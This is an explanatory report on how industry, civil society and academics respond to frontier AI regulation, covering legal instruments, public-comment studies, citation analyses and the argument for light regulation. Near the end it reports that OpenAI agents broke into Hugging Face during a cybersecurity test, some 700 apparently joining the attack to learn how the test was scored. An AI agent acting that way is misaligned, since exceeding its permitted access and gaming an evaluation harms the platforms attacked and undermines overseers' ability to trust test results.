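# How academics, industry and civil society respond to frontier AI regulation

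## The groups and the instruments they responded to

Frontier AI regulation is governments' attempt to set rules for the most capable AI models and the few companies that build them. It took shape in late 2023, when US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI and, two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first international summit on AI safety. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws. President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order and issued several of his own, and the companies have signed several sets of public commitments. At each step, businesses, investors, researchers and campaigners have criticized what governments did, often for opposite reasons.

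### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes such models as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition is relative, a model that counts this year may not count next year, even if it hasn't changed.

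Governments single out frontier models mainly because new dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking, and the Center for American Progress traces the US executive order of June 2026 to that announcement. Rules for frontier models can also leave thousands of smaller firms alone, because only a handful of companies can afford to train such models. And because one model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online, a regulator responsible for a single industry sees only part of what it does.

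A rule needs a more precise definition of a frontier model than "near the top", and lawmakers have used two. One is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can count operations without relying on anyone's judgement. But the count measures the size of the training run and is only a rough indication of what the model can do.

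The June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a direct measure of ability. It requires agencies to build a classified test of how well models perform in cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models". This gets closer to the danger that worried officials, but outsiders cannot check where the line falls, and a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking would not be covered.

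### Four kinds of instrument

People argue about "AI regulation" as if it were one thing, when much of the argument is about which kind of instrument to use.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it binds only them. The June 2026 order gives named officials 30 or 60 days to finish specific tasks. Under its standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. If an agency misses its deadline, it is up to the president to respond.

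An order can still reach companies if it sets an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted. Biden's order relied on the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The law firm Linklaters lists testing and reporting requirements on developers among the order's terms. But the next president can revoke an order. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the legal news site Mondaq notes. (Official documents sometimes cite an order of 23 January for the repeal, but that one told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order.) A president can also drop an order before signing it. The lobbying firm BGR recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May 2026 and rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly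 after his former AI czar David Sacks raised concerns.

A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 targeted state AI laws indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). It set up a task force to sue states, tied some federal broadband money to their AI laws, and told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill would preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject.

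A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes. Undoing a statute usually takes another vote of the legislature, but a court can also strike one down, and Congress can preempt a state statute. The developer xAI has sued to overturn a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department has intervened in the case.

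Statutes are slow to pass because of the same procedures that make them durable. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In the same month, California's governor signed two more state laws, which set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. So Americans who want binding rules have had more success in state capitals than in Washington.

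A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep. Fifteen companies made such promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The largest recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, which Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the terms: internal controls on each model, a company team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

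A company that breaks a promise like this risks displeasing customers, employees, reporters and the officials who asked for it. Consumer law may add a little pressure, since a firm that advertises a safeguard it does not have risks a claim of deception. Otherwise, the company can change its mind without a vote or a hearing.

Summit declarations are the least binding of the four instruments. Governments sign them at the end of an international meeting, but they are not treaties, so parliaments don't ratify them and courts don't apply them. The next host can write a different text without repealing the last one. The first declaration, signed at Bletchley Park in England, had 28 signatories and focused on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The fourth, signed at New Delhi, emphasized innovation and voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk's *US Backs New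 Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 80 countries signed it, including the United States. The United States had faced no consequences for declining to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier.

Binding and voluntary instruments overlap in practice. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which, Fortune (2026) reported, effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Export controls are statutory and carry penalties, but the administration was also designing a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government early access to new models. The Center for American Progress argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when officials punish companies that refuse their requests. This is a fair description of the pressure,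 which comes from a separate power that officials may choose to use. The order behind the scheme expressly declines to authorise a mandatory licence, and a company reading it alone would not see that pressure.

The table lists the main instruments by date. Two of them do not fit neatly into any one of the four kinds. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 states what the administration intended to do, and it binds nobody until an order or a law carries it out. The Paris Call of November 2026 is part declaration and part voluntary commitment, because six countries and ten companies signed the same text (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026).

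| Date | Instrument | Kind | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Testing and reporting for the largest models; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit, United Kingdom | Summit declaration | First summit; centred on safety |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit, South Korea | Summit declaration, with company commitments | Developers promised to publish safety frameworks |
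| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Statute | Duties on general-purpose AI models began a year later |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, France | Summit declaration | Wider agenda; the US and UK did not sign |
| 23 July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Policy plan | Removal of rules the administration saw as obstacles |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 (signed) | State statute | Safety disclosure and incident reporting by frontier developers |
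| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Executive order | Action against state AI laws |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act (signed) | State statute | Safety plans and incident reporting by frontier developers |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit, India | Summit declaration | Innovation and voluntary measures |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release |
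| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Internal controls, outside audit and board oversight at six companies |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Declaration and voluntary commitment | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared incident alerts |

### Who responds

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Five of the accord's six signatories are frontier developers: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which reports call xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Rules on frontier models apply directly to these firms. They can also best afford lawyers and auditors, so they are persistently suspected of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals.

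The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is best known for the chips the others use to train their models. It has more in common with a second, broad group of technology companies: chip makers, cloud providers, businesses that build products on other companies' models, and firms that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of them will never train a frontier model, but they still care about the rules because delays or added costs for developers make the products they rely on later or more expensive, and because a threshold that exempts them today could change.

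Investors include venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, which fund young companies and worry about their compliance costs. Some of the biggest investors are technology companies. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors.

Trade associations such as TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce speak for many companies. Their positions tend to be ones the whole membership can accept, and a company can oppose a bill through its association while taking a milder position under its own name. Lobbying firms, by contrast, work for whichever clients pay them.

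Safety organisations are mostly non-profits concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute is among the best known. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed it as a step in the right direction. He added, in remarks carried by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases.

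Rights, labour and consumer groups usually start with harms that people already face, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, surveillance at work, fraud, and chatbots that mislead children. American examples include the American Civil Liberties Union, the union federation AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports. Much of what they want concerns how employers or banks use AI, and would apply whether or not the underlying model was at the frontier. One of their successes is California's No Robo Bosses Act of September 2026, a labour-backed law that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers.

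Together with the safety organisations, these groups make up most of what people in this debate mean by civil society, which is organisations that are neither government nor business. They often write joint letters. The Trump administration had finished the early-access framework that its June order called for but had kept the document private, and on 9 September 2026 a coalition wrote to Trump about it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opened by praising the administration's efforts on AI and made the modest request that it publish the framework.

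Academics come from computer science, law, economics and political science. They supply much of the evidence that the other groups quote, and legislators value them because they don't represent a client. But their independence varies, since some take research money or computing time from the companies they study, and a few hold posts in both academia and industry. Yann LeCun, a sharp critic of the claim that AI threatens human survival, worked at Meta for over a decade, first as director of its AI research lab and from 2018 as chief AI scientist, while remaining a professor at New York University.

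People also move between the other sectors. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. Officials pushed Burns out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Money moves between sectors too. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. The institute now wants the government to be able to stop AI releases, which would include those of the company Musk now runs.

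A person's employer is only a rough guide to what that person will want. Sacks, a venture capitalist, welcomed the September accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Three weeks earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives".

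## What public comments show about who wants what

US agencies often seek outside views on AI policy by publishing a request for information, which invites the public to submit written comments before officials set a policy. Companies, universities, campaigners and private citizens all answer the same questions, and the agency usually posts their answers online. The comments are therefore one of the few places where an outsider can directly compare a chip maker's demands with a civil rights group's.

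The largest such collection on AI came from the AI Action Plan. The White House science office took suggestions from 6 February to 15 March 2025. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, then posted 10,068 responses.

### Six worldviews

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) tried to work out what the commenters wanted. Paulo Carvão is a former IBM executive now at Harvard Kennedy School, and the other two were Harvard students. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the whole collection. For each comment, the model named the type of institution that sent it and chose a primary and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six. The prompt defined each worldview, listed phrases typical of it and gave rules for close calls.

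| Worldview | What its holders put first | Submitters the researchers placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, deregulation, competitiveness | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, venture capital firms |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, transparency, accountability | Microsoft, IBM, Workday |
| Open AI innovator (no relation to the company OpenAI) | Open-source models and shared data | IBM, Meta, Cloudflare |
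| Safety advocate | Preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI | Anthropic, Intel |
| Public interest AI | Rights, equity, who benefits and who is left out | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset against rival states | Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, CrowdStrike |

The final count was 16 comments from large technology firms, 249 from smaller ones (a group that includes venture capital) and 9,318 from "civil society". The researchers excluded another 485 comments, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", because they were unserious, off-topic or too vague.

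The large firms split roughly by what they sell. OpenAI and the big internet platforms leaned accelerationist, while older suppliers of business technology such as IBM and Microsoft leaned towards responsible AI, by which they meant documentation and voluntary standards. Both camps often raised national security and American leadership. Almost none of these firms made safety a leading concern, though Anthropic was a notable exception, and few said much about public interest AI. The smaller firms' positions varied more. Workday and ServiceNow took positions similar to IBM's, Cloudflare and Snowflake pressed for openness, and most of the accelerationist push came from venture capitalists. In the third group, advocacy organisations and academic centres mostly fell under public interest AI, while companies from outside technology leaned towards responsible AI.

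Companies and advocacy groups differed more clearly on specific policies. Both large and small companies wanted federal law to preempt state AI laws, while advocacy groups tended to welcome states experimenting with their own rules. It was mainly advocacy groups that discussed ways for people to challenge harmful decisions by AI systems, and companies rarely mentioned discrimination. Nearly all the large companies wanted public money or faster permits for power and data centres.

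### Who counted as civil society

The biggest problem with these results is how broadly they define the third group, "civil society". Carvão and colleagues told the model to include every individual, non-profit, academic, news outlet, think tank and government body, every trade association "regardless of the industry they represent", and large companies outside technology. The group therefore contains the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, but also the US Chamber of Commerce, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The researchers kept trade associations separate in their close reading but merged them into this group in the counts, which means that some of the most experienced business lobbies in Washington are counted as civil society.

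Even so, the companies and lobbies are a small part of the group. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, analysed the same 10,068 responses in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) and found that private individuals sent 9,313 of them and organisations sent 721. Excluding the 265 technology firms leaves about 456 organisations in the "civil society" group, alongside some 8,900 individuals. Individuals therefore sent roughly 19 in every 20 comments in that group.

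IFP found that about 95% of the submissions from individuals concerned AI and copyright, many of them about the effect on artists. Under the sorting prompt, the model had to label any comment that stressed fairness for creators as public interest AI. An illustrator angry that a company had trained on her drawings would therefore be in the same category as a civil rights group asking for audits of lending software. Complaints like hers are relevant to policy, but they are poor evidence of what unions, safety groups or universities want done about frontier models.

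The two teams also disagreed about how many of these comments were substantive. Carvão's team discarded about 5% of the collection for lack of substance. IFP judged that more than 90% of the individual submissions, which would be over 8,000, were extremely short and non-substantive. Both teams used AI to read the comments. Any claim about what the public "overwhelmingly" wants, based on this consultation, depends heavily on which cut-off one accepts.

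Carvão and colleagues go too far in calling the responses to the 2025 US request "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", because the only people who responded were those who had heard about the request and cared enough to answer. Different requests also attract different people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied a 2024 US request about open-weight models. It drew only 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals and 9% from firms, and the anonymous individuals strongly favoured open-source AI. The individuals who commented a year later were mostly defending copyright, but this difference should not be read as a change in public opinion.

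IFP's sorting is more useful for comparing organisations because it splits them into ten types. IFP drew 4,784 separate recommendations from the 721 submissions. Compared with the rest, think tanks concentrated on security and export controls, academic bodies on basic science and infrastructure, and advocacy groups on civil rights, ethics and intellectual property. Industry associations and frontier developers both asked for infrastructure and deregulation, and the developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. The Harvard team grouped academics and advocates together, but they asked for quite different things.

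### How far to trust the sorting

Before running the full analysis, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 97% of the comments they kept came from civil society, so a program that labeled every comment "civil society" would have been right about 97% of the time.

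The 85% matters more because the worldviews are the study's main result. It measures whether two models agree, and two models can agree on a wrong answer. If they disagreed on 15% of the 16 large firms, two or three labels would depend on which model was used. The researchers revised the prompt after this comparison, which may have helped, but they report no new agreement figure for the final version.

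Other evidence suggests that a high agreement rate can hide real disagreement about meaning. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four newer language models 1,260 comments on a federal rule about what food shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four distinguished supporters from opponents with about 93% to 96% accuracy. But when the models had to name each comment's main argument in their own words, one produced 137 themes on average and another 237, and the labels hardly overlapped, though some of that gap is just vocabulary. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the models were given a fixed list of 17 categories, but Najera and colleagues concluded that the list had suppressed them without resolving them. A list of six worldviews is even shorter and may hide disagreement in the same way.

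One of the prompt's tie-breaking rules also biases the result toward "national security hawks." The rule was to label a comment that way if it stressed American leadership in international competition. But the request for information was about a plan to promote American leadership, so lobbyists had good reason to use that language whatever they wanted. Some of the comments with this label probably came from firms that wanted cheap electricity and chose language to suit their audience.

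I would therefore put more weight on the 45 submissions the team read closely than on the machine's totals.

### Whether the plan followed the comments

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the comments with those in the administration's Action Plan, published in July 2025, using software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals worried most about how AI would affect people's lives, while other commenters were more concerned with how AI would develop. The plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

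The White House may have done what companies asked, but it is equally possible that it already agreed with them, since Trump had called for removing barriers to AI before anybody commented. It is clearer that officials rarely explain how comments affected their decisions. Aaronson and Moreno looked at consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and did not find policymakers responsive to the comments they received in any of the three.

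### What commenters offer as evidence

If companies do shape policy through comments, they might do it partly by supplying the facts. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described this as "information capture", in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage in shaping the rule. If this happens with AI regulation, comments from businesses should contain more technical evidence than comments from others.

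Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets (a docket is an agency's public file on one proposed rule or request) at ten federal agencies, using only dockets that had led to some government response. After dropping comments under two pages, duplicates from letter-writing campaigns and a few other kinds, they had 2,664. The two-page rule alone removed 8,327 comments by individuals, so probably few of the artists' letters remain. They also separated trade associations, universities, individuals and government bodies from civil society, which avoids the confusion in the Harvard counts.

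A language model then pulled out the sources that each comment cited. In documents the team had marked by hand, it found about 90% of the sentences containing a citation, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The total was 26,540 citations, of which 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government documents and 6% to legal sources.

Longer comments cite more sources, so raw totals would partly reflect length. The team therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others steady. It estimates how many sources a business comment of typical length cites, and the ratio of each other kind of commenter's citations to that number. It also accounts for some organisations citing heavily wherever they comment and some dockets attracting more citations than others. The last column multiplies the business figure,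 about 4.0 sources, by each ratio.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | 95% range for the ratio | Sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) | 4.0 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

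The gap between business and the four groups below it in the table is reliable, but the ranges for those four overlap too much to rank them. Doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business would have to write twice as much as a university to cite the same number of sources.

The gap is wider for research articles. A second regression, broken down by type of source, implies that businesses typically cite about one article for every four comments. Universities cite 7.84 times as many, close to two per comment, and civil society groups cite 3.47 times as many. These ratios come from the paper's regression table, and its chart gives slightly different ones, 8.16 and 3.39. Trade associations cite no more research than the firms they represent, but they cite about three times as many legal sources.

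About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Preprints are normal in computer science, and 43.5% of the ones cited here later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, so citing them is not necessarily a sign of weak evidence. No group relied on preprints significantly more than another after adjusting for comment length and repeat commenters.

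Of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once. Just 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations) made 54.8% of all self-citations. Among cited research works, the self-citation rate was 40.3% for universities and 15.6% for businesses, according to Tran and colleagues' table, although they write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. The university figure needs care, since a large university employs thousands of researchers and a citation to any of them counts. Businesses' research self-citations were more often to preprints (64%, against 38.5% for universities).

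### What the citation gap means

Tran and colleagues find little support for information capture through public comments alone. However, they suspect that AI companies use the slogan "evidence-based policymaking" to delay rules. Companies often call for it, which in practice means asking officials to wait for better evidence before they regulate. Yet when an agency invites evidence, businesses cite less of it than almost any other group, which the researchers see as a deep conflict.

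The number used to support this accusation is not enough to establish it. The accusation still has some merit, because a frontier developer can afford researchers and lawyers, and footnotes are easy to add.

The paper's "business" category includes every kind of company that commented on any of the dockets. The paper doesn't separate the frontier developers who call for evidence-based policy from the many other firms, so readers can't tell how much those developers cite.

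Citations are also a weak measure of quality. The team did not examine how each source was used in the argument, and ten citations can all support the same weak claim. A company's technical report on its own model may be the best evidence available on that model, but it counts as a website if the company posted it on its own site. For the same reason, citations are weak support for the paper's description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the choices open to policymakers. An advocacy group can cite laws, articles and government reports all in support of a single option, and the data do not record which options a comment supports.

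Comments can also contain knowledge that has no citation. Anthropic told the White House that by 2027 training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power. Developers are well placed to make that kind of estimate, and it's useful to anyone planning a power grid. A survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which the paper cites, found that they valued data and technical recommendations in comments, and a company can supply both from its own records. This defence is awkward for industry, however, because an agency can look up a journal article but has no easy way to check a figure that only the company holds. If firms do have an information advantage over regulators, I would expect to find it in uncited claims like these, which counting citations would miss.

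The design may also miss the original form of information capture. Wagner worried about volume, but the regression holds length constant. A firm that sent an agency 300 pages would not stand out if it cited at the usual rate for a comment that long. The team also removed reports and articles that commenters had attached as supplements, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

Companies may leave citations to their trade associations, which cite far more law and more government material. That would explain only part of the pattern, because the associations cite no more research than their members do. A better explanation may be that supporters of a new rule have to show that there is a problem, while opponents can simply say that the case is unproven. Yet companies made many requests of their own in the Action Plan consultation, above all for preemption, and the burden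 of proof for those requests was on them.

Finally, a company may not make its best case in a public comment. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI firms have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it did not change the binding text. A firm with access to senior officials has less reason to put effort into a comment. The concerns that David Sacks reportedly raised about Trump's draft order in May 2026, for instance, would not appear in any comment file.

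## The case for light regulation

Most businesses that want few new AI rules agree that the law should punish people who use AI to defraud or injure others. They object to duties that developers would have to meet before anything had gone wrong, such as outside audits, impact assessments and reports to a regulator.

The most persistent advocate of this view is the investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It has argued for it in essays, podcasts and its submission on the AI Action Plan, and presents itself as the champion of "Little Tech", its name for startups. IBM, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) made overlapping arguments in the same consultation.

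### Waiting for evidence of harm

In March 2025 NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked the White House to let new technologies develop freely "unless there's compelling evidence of serious harm". a16z's submission, which Carvão and colleagues quote, likewise objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear".

The case for waiting is that people are bad at predicting the effects of a new technology, so a legislature that acts early has to guess what the harm will be. If it guesses wrong, firms spend money on precautions that protect nobody, and useful products arrive late or never. Politicians are likely to underrate the harm of acting too soon, because voters notice a harmful product but not a medical tool that a small company gave up on.

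In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a January 2026 podcast episode from a16z, three of the firm's executives argued that lawmakers should not regulate model development until they better understand AI's "marginal risks". A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what people could already do without it. For example, restricting a model that gives out a recipe for poison achieves little if a search engine gives the same recipe.

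IBM's *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND. In IBM's summary, the report found that leading models gave bad actors no advantage in biology beyond what Google searches could. But RAND published the report in March 2024, and its finding covers only the models that the researchers tested. Developers had released stronger models by the time IBM cited it.

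The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) reported that 98% of small businesses used some form of AI tool, that the share using generative AI had almost doubled to 40% in a year, and that adopters' sales and hiring grew faster than those of other firms. These figures are a reason to care about access to AI, but they are weak evidence against regulation. Growing firms may be quicker to buy new software, and none of the figures measures what a safety rule for frontier developers would cost a small business.

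Waiting for harm before acting works best when the harm is common and officials can observe and correct it, but it works badly when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. a16z partly accepted this in late 2025 in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which proposes a federal office to test, before anyone is hurt, whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or could evade human control. However, a16z does not say what a developer would have to do if its model did badly in the tests.

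### Relying on existing law

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues that most of the necessary rules already exist. "There are no exceptions in the law for AI," he writes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Laws against fraud and deceptive selling also apply when AI is used. A person injured by a defective product can often sue its maker, and a16z's roadmap would still let state courts hear such claims.

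The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, told the White House that many uses of AI already fall under federal laws for particular industries, according to the legal news site Just Security. The Chamber wants officials to list existing laws first and then fill any gaps they find.

This approach has the advantage that courts and agencies already know how to apply the laws, which don't go out of date when models change. But Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training, and a16z later asked Congress to give enforcement agencies more money and staff.

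Critics say a16z's own investments show how much existing law misses. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and concluded that many of the companies had knowingly broken rules or designed products to exploit gaps in consumer protection. Johnston chose the most notorious cases, so the survey doesn't show how typical startups behave. Gaps in the law are a reason to write new rules, but companies breaking existing rules is a reason for better enforcement, which a16z says it wants.

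A more serious weakness is that some of the same businesses want to limit the liability that existing law creates. Carvão and colleagues report that True Ventures, another venture capital firm, opposed "onerous liability regimes" that would make developers pay for harm done with their products. It asked for a "SAFETY Act for AI", apparently modelled on a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism products. Google argued that liability for misuse should fall on the businesses that deploy a model, because its developer often cannot see what they do with it. That is reasonable in many cases. But the threat of lawsuits is supposed to make advance rules unnecessary, and it deters developers only if they can be held liable.

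### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller describes seven-person companies where most people have doctorates in computer science and nobody has a legal background. To write an impact report, these companies have to hire someone or pay an outside firm. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that compliance can also take engineers away from the product.

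Suppose a law costs every company it covers $2 million a year in lawyers, auditors and staff time. The table applies this cost to three invented companies. The startup adapts a very large open-weight model that another company trained. The growth company sells software built on other firms' models and trains no large models itself. The frontier developer trains its own models. The last four columns show the cost as a share of revenue.

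| Company | Annual revenue | No exemption | Exempt below $500 million in revenue | Exempt below 10^26 operations | Exempt unless above both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $10 million | 20% | 0 | 20% if the original training counts | 0 |
| Growth company | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier developer | $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the startup's burden is 2,000 times the frontier developer's. Such a law would shield the largest company from competition, even if its sponsors meant to restrain that company.

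A revenue exemption removes all of a startup's compliance costs, but a compute exemption may not. Appenzeller explains that startups commonly build on someone else's open model, and it is unclear whether a law should count the compute used for the original training, the startup's additional training or both. The startup may be unable to find out how much compute the original training used.

Compute thresholds also become outdated as chips improve, and Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb". Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about four quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1,000 times as many as chips did a decade earlier. A single H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold improvement, a single chip would need less than ten months, and a law written for a handful of large companies could apply to hobbyists. Legislators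 can raise the threshold, but a16z doubts they would do so fast enough.

a16z therefore prefers revenue thresholds, yet it objects even to the $500 million line in California's SB 53. Its example is a company with few employees whose sales reached a rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months. This complaint is weak. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass both $500 million in revenue and 10^26 operations, so a company that only builds on other firms' models escapes them. And for a company that does pass both, a $2 million bill is at most 0.4% of revenue. a16z itself says that a company with enough success in the market can probably afford lawyers.

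A model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, so a revenue exemption can miss dangerous models. Appenzeller says that a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million and train a model that some people would call frontier. They might have no sales and so no duties, even if their model was as dangerous as Google's. Fixed costs are a good reason to spare small firms paperwork, but a weak reason to reduce the largest developers' duties.

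### Rules for uses or rules for models

a16z also opposes rules on model development when the developer is large. Perault points out that governments punish people who attack someone with a hammer but don't regulate how to make hammers. They also left alone TCP/IP, the set of technical rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet, and regulated the websites and applications built on it. In a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the firm calls regulating development "a bank shot". Prosecuting people who commit fraud aims straight at the problem, whereas an impact assessment asks a toolmaker to predict who might commit fraud with the tool.

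The best reason to regulate uses of AI is that one model can draft both a contract and a phishing email, and often only the user knows whether the purpose is harmful. Rules on uses can also be stricter where the risks are greater. Google told the White House that autocorrect does not carry the same risks as an AI tool in an emergency room, although both might use the same kind of model.

But the history is selective. Governments regulate how companies make aircraft, cars and medicines, because the user often can't detect a fault in time and the maker can. A hammer also does nothing until somebody uses it, while AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and there was no criminal user to prosecute. The evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation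 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

A defender of use-based rules can fairly answer that OpenAI was itself the user and that a court can hold it responsible for carelessness. But the obvious stages at which to prevent such a break-in are the model's training and testing, where a16z wants the fewest rules.

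### Suppliers and investors

Business suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft make a milder case than the investors. IBM asked for voluntary impact assessments and bias testing instead of compulsory outside audits. It also wanted developers to keep better records of where training data came from. Microsoft argued that AI will spread widely only if people trust the technology and the organisations using it.

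How companies make money helps explain their different views on regulation. Banks have to answer to their own regulators, so documentation makes an AI system easier to sell to them. Venture capital funds make money when young companies grow quickly, and assessments slow that growth. True Ventures called impact assessments for algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Meta, which runs its own platforms, complained that differing state laws created an "unworkable regulatory environment".

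In its submission, the NVCA asked for large public investment in research and continued federal grants to small businesses. It also tied American competitiveness to how easily investors can cash out of startups, including by selling them to bigger companies. This is in some tension with a16z's description of Little Tech as the challenger to those companies.

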